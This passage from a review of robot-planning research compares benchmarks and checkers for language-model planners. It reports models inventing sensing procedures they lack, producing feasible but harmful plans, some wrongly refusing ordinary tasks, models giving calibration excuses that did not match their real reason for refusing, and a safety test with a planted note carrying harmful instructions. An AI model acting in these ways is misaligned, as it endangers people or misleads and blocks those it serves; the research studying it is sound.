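The benchmark uses 1,250 real images from five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each scene in a fixed format that covered the objects, their sizes and their states. Ordinary code then applied rules to the description and filled in sentence templates. For example, if the description listed a large object and a small container, the code could produce an instruction to put the object in the container. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this method, which is that an error in the description can make an instruction that was meant to be impossible reasonable.

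GPT-5.4 Mini classified each response as an attempt to act or an abstention, such as a refusal or a request for clarification. On 200 responses that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 97.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model abstained.

| Model | All instructions | Missing capability | Physical infeasibility (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 44.8% | 13 |
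| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 17.9% | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 7.2% | 4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 19.6% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 8.5% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 9.5% | 5 |

Abstaining was the right response every time, so these are poor results. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot tasks, did worse overall than three general models. The infeasibility column has too few items to rank any model except perhaps Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well ahead.

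When GPT-5.4 failed on questions about missing senses, it often made up a way to answer them. Yeke and colleagues used a language model to sort these failures by type. In 188 cases, GPT-5.4 proposed a physical test, such as squeezing an object to see whether it was soft, although the robot had no sense of touch. In another 103, it invented a sensing procedure, such as taking an item to an "odor sensor area".

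The benchmark covers only a narrow part of a robot's limits. The missing capabilities are almost all senses, such as smell, hearing and temperature sensing. The infeasible instructions all involve putting an object into a container too small for it, which no robot could do. No category tests whether a particular arm can reach a shelf or lift a box. The results are therefore good evidence that planners overlook a missing sense, but they provide little evidence about whether planners respect the limits on reach, load and grip that a capability description would normally contain.

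The prompt also encouraged the models to act. It listed what the robot could do (see, manipulate objects and move around) but not the senses it lacked. It then told the model to say what it would do to complete the task, and did not say that the model could decline.

### Why more reasoning seemed to make things worse

Yeke and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 Mini at four levels of reasoning effort. With no reasoning, it abstained on 14.2% of instructions, compared with 14.8% at low effort, 11.6% at medium and 9.8% at high. They suggest that a model with more time to think finds a workaround instead of recognising that it should stop. In the DeepMind test, by contrast, longer reasoning reduced violations.

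Most of the conflict disappears when the results are split by category. There were 267 fewer abstentions at high reasoning effort than with no reasoning. Missing objects account for 102 of that drop and underspecified requests for 158, which leaves only seven for the other six categories combined. For missing capability, the abstention rate rose from 25.6% with no reasoning to 40.9% at low effort, then fell to 30.1% and 24.7% as effort increased further. For physical infeasibility, abstentions rose from none of the 50 items to four.

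So more reasoning made this model more likely to guess what a vague instruction meant, but hardly changed how it treated the robot's limits, though a little reasoning helped it notice when the robot lacked a sense. The DeepMind prompts also stated a limit that the model could compare with each object, whereas the RoboAbstention prompt gave it a task to complete. Extra reasoning may plausibly go into checking the limit in the first case and into finding a way to finish the task in the second. Nobody has tested that explanation by swapping the prompts.

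### How far a better prompt goes

Changing the prompt made a far bigger difference than reasoning. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, Yeke and colleagues added a policy to the prompt that described abstaining as valid and listed when to do it. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6's score rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rose from 15.4% to 88.3%. Also adding worked examples raised the scores to 93.6% and 88.6%.

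These gains suggest that the models could already recognise most of the problems but had treated the original prompt as an instruction to proceed. However, the new policy is close to an answer key, because it describes each of the benchmark's categories and the worked examples include one from each. A real robot will also meet problems that nobody thought to list.

More seriously, all 1,000 instructions called for abstention, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The longer prompt included one example of a task the robot should carry out, but Yeke and colleagues did not test the models on any such tasks. The experiment therefore did not measure wrongful refusal, and the 93.6% could come from a planner that also refuses many useful tasks. In Butter-Bench, as described earlier, one model did wrongly refuse to fetch butter because it lacked arms, which it did not need.

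A fair test would pair possible instructions with similar impossible ones, and report how often a model refuses the possible ones and accepts the impossible ones. For a robot with a stated limit of 10 kg, it might show an 8 kg box and a 12 kg box. The 8 kg box is needed to distinguish a model that applies the limit from one that refuses lifting tasks in general.

### What a single picture leaves out

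Because the pictures in the DeepMind test are generated, the boxes in them have no real weight, and the correct answer depends on what the raters thought such a box would weigh. The raters had to agree, which removed the doubtful cases. Such cases are common in warehouses, where a box of pillows looks the same as a box of books. On a real robot, the sensible response is often to lift the box slightly and measure its weight, but the test gives no credit for that because it accepts only pixel coordinates.

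RoboAbstention has a similar problem with searching. Its judge counts a response as abstention if the model says it cannot see the mug and would first scan the area for it. But the failures include 287 responses in which GPT-5.4 proposed a search and then continued with the task, for example by scanning a desk for a missing note and picking it up once found. This is often a good plan for a robot that can move around. Its safety depends on what the robot does if it finds no note, which the test does not cover.

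Single answers can also make a planner look more dangerous than the whole robot would be, because the motion software may reject a target that is out of reach. But a model that answers every question correctly may still make mistakes about what the gripper is holding ten steps into a plan. Benchmarks that score whole plans, such as DESPITE, come closer to testing for this second problem.

The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Every picture in the DeepMind test contains a forbidden object, and every instruction in RoboAbstention has something wrong with it. If one warehouse task in 100 had a problem like this, and the planner got 40% of those tasks wrong, it would make the error in four tasks per 1,000, and some of those errors would be harmless. I made up the one-in-100 figure. Without a real figure for how often robots meet such situations, nobody can turn a violation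 rate into a share of unsafe behaviour.

### Newer models and ASIMOV-Agentic

The high violation rates of 2025 are probably out of date for the best models. In July 2026, Google launched a new planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and published results on a test called Safety Instruction Following. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says the test measures how well a model keeps to physical constraints during reasoning tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post, gives the scores from Google's chart: 97.9% for ER 2, 95.9% for Claude Opus 5, 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.2% for ER 1.6.

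If a score of 97.9% means that 2.1% of answers broke a limit, the improvement since 2025 is very large. It is hard to be more exact without knowing how closely the new test matches the 164 older items. Google released ER 1.6 only in April 2026, and it still failed more than half the time, so a recent model built for robots does not necessarily respect a stated limit. Two general models scored above 90%, which suggests that the weakness was never inherent in this kind of model.

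At 97.9%, a planner would still break a stated limit about once in every 48 such choices. That is too often for a robot with no other protection, but a separate checker would have far fewer violations to catch than with the planners of 2025.

Google introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, at the same launch. It treats the planner as an agent that moves the robot by calling a vision-language-action model as a tool. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict that a task is possible, and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it tests whether the planner monitors its surroundings.

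This design is closer to the decisions a working robot's planner has to make. Testing feasibility predictions could also expose wrongful refusals if the benchmark includes enough tasks that the robot can do. The launch posts give no scores for any of these abilities. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers readers to a separate safety technical report for them. The 97.9% score is for following stated constraints and doesn't measure how well the model judges feasibility or asks for help.

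*ARC* points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the whole system or settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Even if the model scored well, whoever installs the robot would still have to work that out. The model card tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

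## Task experiments: plans the robot cannot carry out and harmful plans it can

Question tests score single answers. To measure how much harm comes from capability mismatch, an experiment must score whole plans. Each plan needs two scores, one for whether the robot could carry it out and one for whether trying would harm anyone or anything. An example task is putting down a knife while a child is nearby.

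| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasible** | The robot opens a drawer, puts the knife in and closes it. | The robot leaves the knife on a table next to the child. |
| **Infeasible** | The plan forgets to open the drawer, and the robot's software rejects the step. | The plan forgets to open the drawer, and the robot pushes the knife against it and drops it near the child. |

If capability mismatch is the root cause of unsafe behaviour, most harm should fall in the bottom right cell, and a checker that blocks infeasible plans should prevent it. The same checker would pass every plan in the top row, including the one involving the knife on the table.

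### Scoring feasibility and safety apart

The top row comes from *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 language models on a benchmark called DESPITE. The benchmark has 12,279 tasks, which another language model wrote from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms and hospital injury records. People then reviewed the tasks that passed automatic checks and rejected about a third.

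Each task is a PDDL problem. The model receives the available actions with their preconditions and effects, the starting facts and the goal. The facts include safety-relevant ones, such as a child being near the table, but the problem does not label which actions are dangerous. A hidden version of the problem adds a danger counter, d, which starts at zero. For example, putting the knife on the table raises d only if the child is near at that moment.

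A program replays the model's plan against both versions. The plan is feasible if it is valid in the STRIPS sense, and safe if it is valid and d is still zero at the end. No language model judges the result, so the same plan always gets the same verdict.

The main results cover 1,044 tasks that had proved hard for a panel of seven models. Five of the 23 models produced feasible plans for over 90% of these tasks.

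| Model | Feasible plans | Share of feasible plans that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, thinking on | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a valid plan on 0.4% of tasks and produced a dangerous one on 28.3%. A perfect feasibility checker would have caught only the first kind of failure. A better description of the robot's arm would not have prevented the published examples of dangerous plans, in which a kitchen robot salts a dish without checking how salty it already is and a delivery robot interrupts a church service.

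These models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date for the best planners. The relation between the two scores may last longer. To compare weak planners with strong ones, Zhang and colleagues also calculate "safety intention". Before each step, the program changes the state so that the step's preconditions hold, then applies the step and sees whether it triggers a danger. This shows whether the plan would have been safe had the robot been able to follow it. Across all 23 models, a simple product fits the results closely:

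share of tasks completed safely ≈ feasibility × safety intention

For DeepSeek with thinking on, that is 0.993 × 0.569, or 56.5%, and the measured figure was 56.3%.

So the share of tasks with a feasible but dangerous plan is roughly feasibility × (1 − safety intention), which also grows as feasibility improves. With thinking off, DeepSeek produced safe plans for 19.0% of tasks and feasible but dangerous ones for 32.4%. With thinking on, those figures rose to 56.3% and 43.0%. The model respected preconditions much more often with thinking on, so more of its dangerous plans would run to the end and do harm.

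The two kinds of failure also depend on different things. Longer plans made feasibility much harder to achieve but had little effect on safety intention. When the safe plan needed more steps than the dangerous one, models did worse on safety intention but no worse on feasibility. In a small experiment on 50 tasks, Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list the model could choose from. GPT-5 mini's safety rate fell by 22.9 points, which infeasible plans cannot explain because its feasibility stayed near-perfect.

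DESPITE does not measure what share of all harm comes from feasible plans, however. Its pipeline kept a task only if planning software could find both a safe plan and a dangerous one, so every task has a feasible way to do harm. The bottom right cell is empty by definition, because the formal model has no next state when a precondition fails, so the robot never drops the knife. Safety intention doesn't capture harm from failed attempts either, because it repairs the precondition instead of simulating the attempt.

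### When a missing step counts as a danger

Son, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures*, looked for the stage of planning where safety fails. Their framework, SAFEL, uses a set of 942 household scenarios called EmbodyGuard. More than half are malicious commands, which the model should refuse. The other 400 or so are ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, such as heating a chicken that is still wrapped in foil. All 13 models correctly accepted every ordinary request, so only their plans matter for these requests.

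SAFEL tests three stages separately. In goal interpretation, the model turns the request into a final state, in which the foil should be off the chicken. In transition modelling, it writes the missing parts of an action's definition. For the ordinary requests, these are the preconditions. In action sequencing, it puts actions in order, and a symbolic simulator runs the plan.

All six of the largest models scored lowest on action sequencing. OpenAI's o1 did best, producing a successful plan 44.75% of the time. In goal interpretation it found 70.6% of the required facts about single objects and 93.8% of those about relations between objects, and in transition modelling it averaged 46.6%. Goal interpretation and transition modelling give partial credit, while one bad step fails a whole plan in action sequencing, so the gap between stages is less informative than the reasons the plans failed.

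For o1, the 55.25% of plans that failed break down as follows:

- Missing step: 34.00%
- Grammar, such as an action that does not exist: 12.25%
- Goal not reached: 4.75%
- Affordance, meaning an unsuitable use of an object: 4.25%

Missing steps involving basic actions, such as grasping and opening, accounted for 24.5 of the 34 points. Those involving special actions written for the hazards, such as unwrapping foil, accounted for the other 9.5. Across the models, the two most common patterns were using an object without holding it or without a free hand, and moving an object through a closed door.

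Whether these are capability errors depends on how strictly one uses the term. The plan wrongly assumes that the robot can put soup into a microwave that is closed at that moment, but the robot is physically able to open it. The prompt had also told the model that the robot holds one object at a time and must open a container before using what is inside. The model did not apply this description, and a program that tracks preconditions would easily catch the error. Even the affordance errors were mostly not about the robot's body. The two most common were putting food or fragile items on the floor or an unstable surface, and using a blade on an unsafe target.

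Son and colleagues treat all of these failures as unsafe. That label seems too broad for missing steps. A robot that reaches a closed microwave may spill the soup, or its software may reject the step and stop, and a symbolic simulator does not show which would happen. Similarly, the validator that Xu and colleagues use returns "unsafe" mainly when a precondition fails. Anyone who counts this way will find capability mismatch behind most unsafe plans, largely because of how "unsafe" is defined.

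EmbodyGuard also contains few hazards that come from the limits of a robot's body. Overloading and bad grasps make up about 2.6% of the ordinary requests, compared with 25.5% for spills and contamination.

### Adding safety rules and leaving the robot's description alone

Researchers can test whether mismatch is the root cause of harm by correcting the capability description. They can also give the planner safety rules but no new information about the robot. If harm then falls sharply, mismatch was not the main cause of that harm.

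In *CAPSafe*, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on 243 household tasks in a text simulator. Each scene has an average of 12 hazards, and every task has at least one safe plan. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93.42% of the tasks but only 35.80% safely. When it was given examples of safe plans and a list of safety guidelines, it completed 93.83% of the tasks, and 76.13% safely.

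Some of that gain comes from guidelines that summarised the benchmark's own hazards, so a robot in a real kitchen would probably gain less. But the model could already recognise unsafe actions. When Farag and colleagues showed it single actions and asked whether each was safe, it identified 99.2% of the unsafe ones, though it also wrongly rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. Its main difficulty was applying that knowledge while planning about 20 steps.

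*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that controlled robot arms step by step using camera images. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. In some tasks, the robot should refuse, as when the user asks it to put a phone in a bowl of water. In others, it should find a safer route, such as going around a laptop while carrying a drink. The remaining tasks involve a sudden event (a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell), a planted note with harmful instructions, or a fact from an earlier request, such as an allergy.

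The added safety layer is also called LEASH. It has three gates, each of which uses a fast decision model to score safety from the camera images and a written policy. The task gate checks the request before planning starts, the action gate checks each proposed action, and the commit gate checks again just before the gripper opens or the robot pours. If the action or commit gate rejects a step, the planner has to propose something else.

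Reviewers watched every run and labelled it harmful or not. The table gives harm rates over 276 simulated runs for each entry and counts for the 13 physical runs.

| Model | Simulation, without LEASH | Simulation, with LEASH | Physical, without LEASH | Physical, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
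| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without the gates, harm rates ranged from 9.06% to 76.92%, but the low figure comes from simulation and the high one from Grok 4.7's 13 physical runs. "Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, and in some categories just trying to grasp the dangerous object, so these are not injury rates. Even a result of 0 in 13 physical runs is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

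Only the version with LEASH gave the planner the written policy, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the gates from that of the rules. The rules probably accounted for much of the combined effect. In simulation, the task gate stopped only about half of the requests that the robot should have refused, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the rest themselves.

The policy's 13 rules cover hazards such as electronics near liquids and flames near paper, and none of them limits the arm's reach, load or grip. Most of RoboRisk's hazards are semantic in this way, and a pure capability check would miss them. It would allow a plan to put a phone in a bowl of liquid, for example, because the phone is light, the bowl is within reach and the path is clear. The large drop in harm is therefore good evidence that most of the harm the stronger planners did in RoboRisk had little to do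 with the arm's limits.

Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the weaker planners' harm to unstable motion, without saying how much. Grok 4.7 hit the tabletop and the camera on the robot's wrist. GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in simulation, and moved the physical arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers left it out of the physical tests. These failures are the closest RoboRisk comes to the bottom right cell of the first table. The arm could have moved smoothly, but the planner could not control it well enough to carry out its own plan.

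A planner's own account of its limits is poor evidence of a mismatch between its plan and the robot's abilities. On the physical robot, every model except Grok 4.7 declined to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand that stood in for a person's. When the researchers had asked about this behaviour during development, the models cited camera accuracy and calibration errors. The researchers then replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, without changing the cameras or calibration, and the same models began the task at once. This suggests that the presence of a person was the more likely reason for the refusals.

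### Root cause, or one cause among several

One could argue that mismatch is the root cause because a capability holds only under stated conditions. On this view, the robot can safely put a knife on a table only when no child is near, so the dangerous plan in DESPITE assumes a capability the robot lacks. A complete description of the capability would include that condition, and an ordinary precondition check would then block the plan. DESPITE's hidden danger conditions have this form, so nothing technical prevents writing them as preconditions.

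But if every circumstance that makes an action harmful counts as a limit on the robot's capability, the claim is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. It also no longer helps anyone decide what to fix. It helps to ask whether a different robot would remove the hazard. A stronger arm can lift a 15 kg box that would overload a weaker one, so that limit belongs in a description of the arm. Putting a phone in water ruins it whichever arm does it, so the rule against doing so belongs in a safety policy that robots with different bodies can share.

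A better argument for the root-cause position is that these experiments leave out much of the harm that mismatch would cause. DESPITE, SAFEL and CAPSafe do not simulate physical forces, so an overloaded arm cannot drop anything. RoboRisk deliberately does not test grasping. In some of its simulated scenes, a hidden weld holds the object once the gripper closes around it. In most of its physical runs that involved finding a safer route or reacting to a sudden event, the object started in the gripper. Low rates of mismatch harm in these tests are therefore weak evidence that such harm is rare.

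Surveys describe several ways a plan can go wrong. Gao and colleagues list breaking task rules, exceeding physical capabilities and relying on missing information. Kim and colleagues trace unsafe plans to errors in goals, constraints, preconditions or the order of steps. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds perception failures, since a planner cannot apply a rule about a hazard that the cameras missed. DESPITE, SAFEL and CAPSafe also leave out this cause, because they give the planner a complete and correct text description of the scene. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) distinguishes missed hazards from faulty plans and failed movements, so researchers can at least count each type.

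The experiments show that feasible plans are often unsafe. For strong planners in DESPITE and CAPSafe, feasible but harmful plans far outnumber infeasible ones. This is strong evidence that a mismatch between plans and the robot's abilities is not the single root cause of harm. The evidence that mismatch is a smaller cause than the others is weaker, because the benchmark designers chose which hazards to include. A benchmark with many heavy boxes and slippery bottles could reverse the ranking, and only accident data could show which mix of hazards is realistic.

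A fairer comparison would include both kinds of hazard in the same physical tasks and run the same planner with no help, with an accurate capability description, with safety rules, and with both. It would also have to let the robot attempt steps it cannot perform, so that the results include overloads and dropped objects, and use props that make these failures harmless.

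## Experiments that check plans against declared skills and preconditions

Several groups have measured the effect of capability mismatch by running the same planner with and without a checker. The checkers in this section work mainly from a declared list of the robot's skills, with the preconditions and effects of each. Like the earlier tests of body models and robot resumes, nearly all of these experiments count completed tasks rather than harmful actions.

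### One plan through the loop

Most of these systems run the same loop. The planner proposes a step or a whole plan, and the checker compares each skill's preconditions with the current state. If a precondition fails, the checker adds an error message to the planner's prompt, and the planner proposes something else. The loop ends when a proposal passes or the system runs out of attempts.

*CAPE*, a 2024 conference paper by Raman, Cohen and colleagues, gives an early example. Their system asked a language model for a plan to organise a pantry. The model proposed walking to the pantry, looking at it, walking to the cereal and putting the cereal in the pantry. The first three steps passed the precondition check. The fourth requires the robot to be holding the cereal, but its hand was empty, so the system sent the model the message "I am not holding cereal". The model proposed grabbing the cereal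 instead. That step passed, and the model continued planning with the cereal in the robot's hand.

Sometimes one repair leads to another. A Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with one arm, was preparing things for a run and tried to pick up an energy drink while holding a cap, which would have required a second hand. When the checker reported that the hand was full, the model proposed putting the cap on the door. The checker rejected this too, because the robot was not near the door, and the model then proposed walking there.

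The planning model never received the list of skills or their preconditions, so its only information about the robot's limits came from the error messages. A separate program evaluated the preconditions, and a second language model matched each proposed sentence to the nearest skill.

### What the error message adds

Raman and colleagues compared their loop, CAPE, with SayCan, which filters out steps that the robot is unlikely to manage but doesn't explain why. In a simulated household, they gave SayCan perfect knowledge of the preconditions. All of its plans were therefore executable, but human judges rated only 28.9% of them as achieving the task. The best version of CAPE reached 49.6%, although slightly fewer of its plans (96.3%) were executable from start to finish.

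On the physical Spot, they also varied how much detail the message contained. The judges rated 18.3% of plans correct when the message reported only that the step had failed, and 31.7% when it named the violated precondition. Adding a few worked examples of repairs raised this to between 45% and 50%. But these results come from six tasks in two rooms, and the judges often disagreed. In the much larger simulated test, naming the precondition gained only 1.5 points over the vague message.

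They also tested a faulty checker by making SayCan's otherwise perfect checks wrong 6% of the time, at random. The share of correct plans fell from 28.9% to 22.6% in simulation and from 28.3% to 16.7% on the robot.

### Checking before the plan is finished

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, and it may reach a valid plan and then replace it with an invalid one. Xu and colleagues' system, SafeInferCom, therefore checks plans while the model is still reasoning. It pauses the model at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. It then prompts the same model, on a side copy of the text, to write down the plan its reasoning implies so far, and passes that plan to VAL. Finally, it discards the side copy and acts on one of three verdicts.

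- Valid: the robot can execute the plan and the plan reaches the goal. The system stops the model and returns the plan.
- Safe but not goal: every step is executable, but the plan does not reach the goal. The model continues reasoning.
- Unsafe: a step violates a precondition or an explicit safety rule. The system inserts the error into the model's reasoning. If the same violation turns up at three checkpoints in a row, it tells the model to rethink the whole plan.

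Xu and colleagues tested three sizes of a DeepSeek reasoning model on 500 problems from five standard planning puzzles, including stacking blocks and operating a lift. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.8 |
| Check the finished plan, up to three rounds | 13.6 | 83.2 | 92.6 |
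| Check during reasoning | 14.2 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Both | 19.6 | 90.8 | 98.4 |

Checking during reasoning did about as well as the ordinary loop with the largest model and slightly worse with the medium-sized one. The combination did best at every model size.

Stopping the largest model at its first valid plan, without telling it about preconditions, raised its score from 82.8% to 88.6%. That is more than half the gain from checking during reasoning. In the lift puzzles, 84.4% of that model's failed answers came after a valid plan had appeared in its reasoning.

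"Unsafe" here mostly means that a precondition failed, such as when a plan moves a block that has another block on top of it. The rise to 98.4% therefore shows that the model made more valid plans, not that it became less dangerous.

Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches through possible actions, solved all 500 problems, so a language model may be unnecessary when a complete PDDL description exists. Xu and colleagues intend their approach for settings where a checker is available but a ready-made search planner isn't. In one such setting, the household simulator VirtualHome, checking both during and after reasoning raised the middle model's success rate from 20% to 69% and the largest model's from 34% to 61%. Even with the checker's feedback, the models left 31% and 39% of the tasks unsolved, partly because a model sometimes repeats the same error until it runs out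 of attempts.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026. The DESPITE results showed that stronger planners violate fewer preconditions, so they probably have less to gain.

### Letting a search program make the repair

A symbolic planner, a search program like Fast Downward, can repair a plan without sending the error back to the language model. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) describe a system that does this, SCLPlan, in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*. The language model first translates the request into a goal, and the symbolic planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds none, the language model proposes the next step, and the symbolic planner looks for any actions needed to meet that step's preconditions from the current state. The robot carries out those actions before taking the step, for example picking up an apple before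 placing it in a container.

They tested the system on a Spot with an arm, using GPT-4o as the language model. There were ten tasks, and they report one outcome per task for each method:

- SCLPlan completed all 10.
- The language model with the precondition check, but without the search for a complete plan, completed 7.
- The language model alone completed 5.
- The symbolic planner alone completed 3.

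One task shows why the symbolic planner did badly by itself. The robot had to get a bag from a person who would hand it over only in exchange for a drink. A symbolic planner needs the effects of each action listed beforehand, and nobody can list everything a person might say.

Ten out of ten is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The evidence for the precondition check is also weaker than it appears from the totals. The version with the check completed five tasks that the language model alone failed, but it failed three that the language model alone completed. A five-to-three split could easily be chance. SCLPlan completed five tasks that the language model failed and failed none that it completed, which is more convincing, but the sample is still small.

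The simulated tests are much better evidence. On 134 household tasks in a text simulator, adding only the precondition check, with the same prompts, raised GPT-4o's success rate from 61.9% to 97.0% and GPT-4o mini's from 35.1% to 81.3%. About a quarter of the steps that the two models proposed were invalid, so unmet preconditions were probably the main reason they failed. Byrd and colleagues also wrote 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg with no "cook" command. The symbolic planner almost never found a complete plan for these, but the precondition check still raised the number of tasks GPT-4o completed from 5 to 12, and the full system completed 15.

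These gains depended on good information. An expert wrote the preconditions and effects by hand, the simulators supplied the true state, and for the physical robot, somebody labelled in advance which kinds of object it could pick up. The experiments show how much an accurate description helps, but they don't measure the effort needed to produce one.

Automatic repair could also create a hazard. The Spot's skills included placing an object in a container and dropping it, and both leave the hand empty. If the robot is holding a glass and the next step needs an empty hand, dropping the glass is probably the shortest repair, and no precondition gives the planner a reason to put it down instead. An engineer would have to penalize dropping in the search or allow it only for unbreakable objects.

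### When the robot has a different tool

The errors so far mostly concern the order of steps, but a skill can also call a command that the robot doesn't have. For example, a skill written for a two-finger gripper might release an object with the command `open_gripper`, but an arm with a suction cup has no gripper to open.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, use a skill ontology, a structured record of which capabilities each robot has, which commands provide them, and what each command requires and changes. A program builds the record from the standard files that describe a robot's joints and tools, from notes on each command that a person writes once per robot, and from the code of existing skills. It treats two commands as interchangeable if they have equivalent effects under compatible preconditions. For example,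 `open_gripper` and `deactivate_vacuum` both release whatever the robot is holding, so the program links them.

When a skill moves to a new robot, the RECENT system compares the commands in the skill's code with those the robot has. For example, it marks a call to `open_gripper` and gives a small language model `deactivate_vacuum` as a hint, and the model rewrites only the marked part. RECENT turns conditions that can't be settled in advance, such as whether a grasp will be stable, into tests that run while the robot works. If a test fails, the model patches later parts of the code.

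Choi and colleagues first validated the skills on one arm with a two-finger gripper, then moved them to other simulated robots. RECENT completed 73.0% of attempts at 20 long tasks on different arms and 82.5% of those at 12 tasks with different grippers. The best alternative using the same small model completed 42.0% and 52.2%. GPT-5.2-Codex, a far larger model that wrote the control code without RECENT, completed 67.5% and 74.9%.

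They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without guidance from the ontology, success fell from 83.3% to 21.7%, but that version also had to rewrite whole skills, so the drop has two possible causes. A cleaner comparison, which kept the small edits but chose each replacement by how similar the commands' names were, scored 58.3%. The full system's 25-point advantage came from knowing what the commands do, which is not clear from the names `open_gripper` and `deactivate_vacuum`. This is good evidence that correcting a capability mismatch makes tasks succeed, because the tasks and the language model stayed the same.

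The ontology covers only 40 commands on five robots. If a capability is missing from it, the system has nothing to substitute and the robot needs a new skill. The ontology can also match commands that differ in practice. It links closing a gripper with switching on a vacuum because both acquire a grasp, but a suction cup may fail to seal against a rough box that two fingers could hold easily.

### Programs and language models as checkers

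The checkers described so far are deterministic programs, so they always return the same result for the same plan and state. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents one called VeBot, which works like a compiler. The language model writes its plan in a small command language, and VeBot checks that every command exists, that its parameters have the right type and range, and that any prerequisite commands come first. For example, it rejects a command to move backward by −0.5, because the distance must be positive, and a "goto" command if the mapping software hasn't started. The error message gives the line and the cause. A second stage checks movements against the robot's current map as the robot works.

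On 15 tasks with a physical household robot, VeBot succeeded 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the language model, compared with 33% to 53% for a method in which the language model wrote its own checks into the code. Nie and colleagues found that those checks often left out critical commands.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward VeBot. Its command language is simpler than the Python that the rival had to write, and only VeBot had the second stage, so the systems differed in more than the type of checker. In addition, a task counted as a success if the program ran without errors, which VeBot is designed to remove.

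*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) instead uses a language model as the checker. The model first translates the task into temporal logic, a notation for what must happen eventually, always or until something else happens. It then checks each step alongside its neighbours and keeps, moves or removes it, or adds a missing step. For example, it can detect that a plan for making tea has no step that puts tea in the cup, even if no engineer has declared this as a precondition.

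One experiment tested plan checking on household plans written by a small model and compared the results with reference plans. The original plans averaged 10.28 missing actions and 16.48 ordering errors.

| Checker | Missing actions | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.28 | 16.48 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 11.18 | 15.12 |
| Claude | 10.17 | 9.47 |

Claude corrected much of the ordering but hardly any of the omissions, and Llama made the omissions worse. This is a serious weakness because precondition checks are good at finding missing steps, as in the cereal example.

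But the scoring is crude. It compares plans position by position, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as an ordering error, and it penalises any sensible plan that differs from the reference. Results from a model with one billion parameters are also very weak evidence of how well current models could check plans. Grigorev and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a better way to match plans to a robot's capabilities.

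A stronger model can help check for hazards that nobody has declared. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, recognised almost all of the unsafe actions in CAPSafe, though it also rejected many safe ones. It seems sensible to use a program to check declared preconditions, where an exact answer exists, and a language model to check the rest.

Even with a deterministic checker, a language model can cause errors by misstating the plan. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to extract the plan implied by another model's reasoning at 128 checkpoints. Its plans matched a human reading 62.5% of the time, and the mismatches often came from added steps that were not in the reasoning. When the model that had done the reasoning extracted the plans itself, 87.5% matched. Wherever the extracted plan didn't match, VAL would have checked a plan that differed from the one in the reasoning.

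### Supervisors that meet their specification and never finish

Engineers can generate a robot's decision program from its list of capabilities, with a proof that the program meets its specification, instead of checking plans one at a time. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) do this for supervisors, which are programs that start one capability at a time and choose the next based on the reported outcome, such as success or failure. Engineers write down the capabilities, their preconditions and the goal. Synthesis software then looks for a supervisor that keeps its guarantees whatever the surroundings do, as long as they satisfy stated assumptions. If such a supervisor exists, the specification is realizable.

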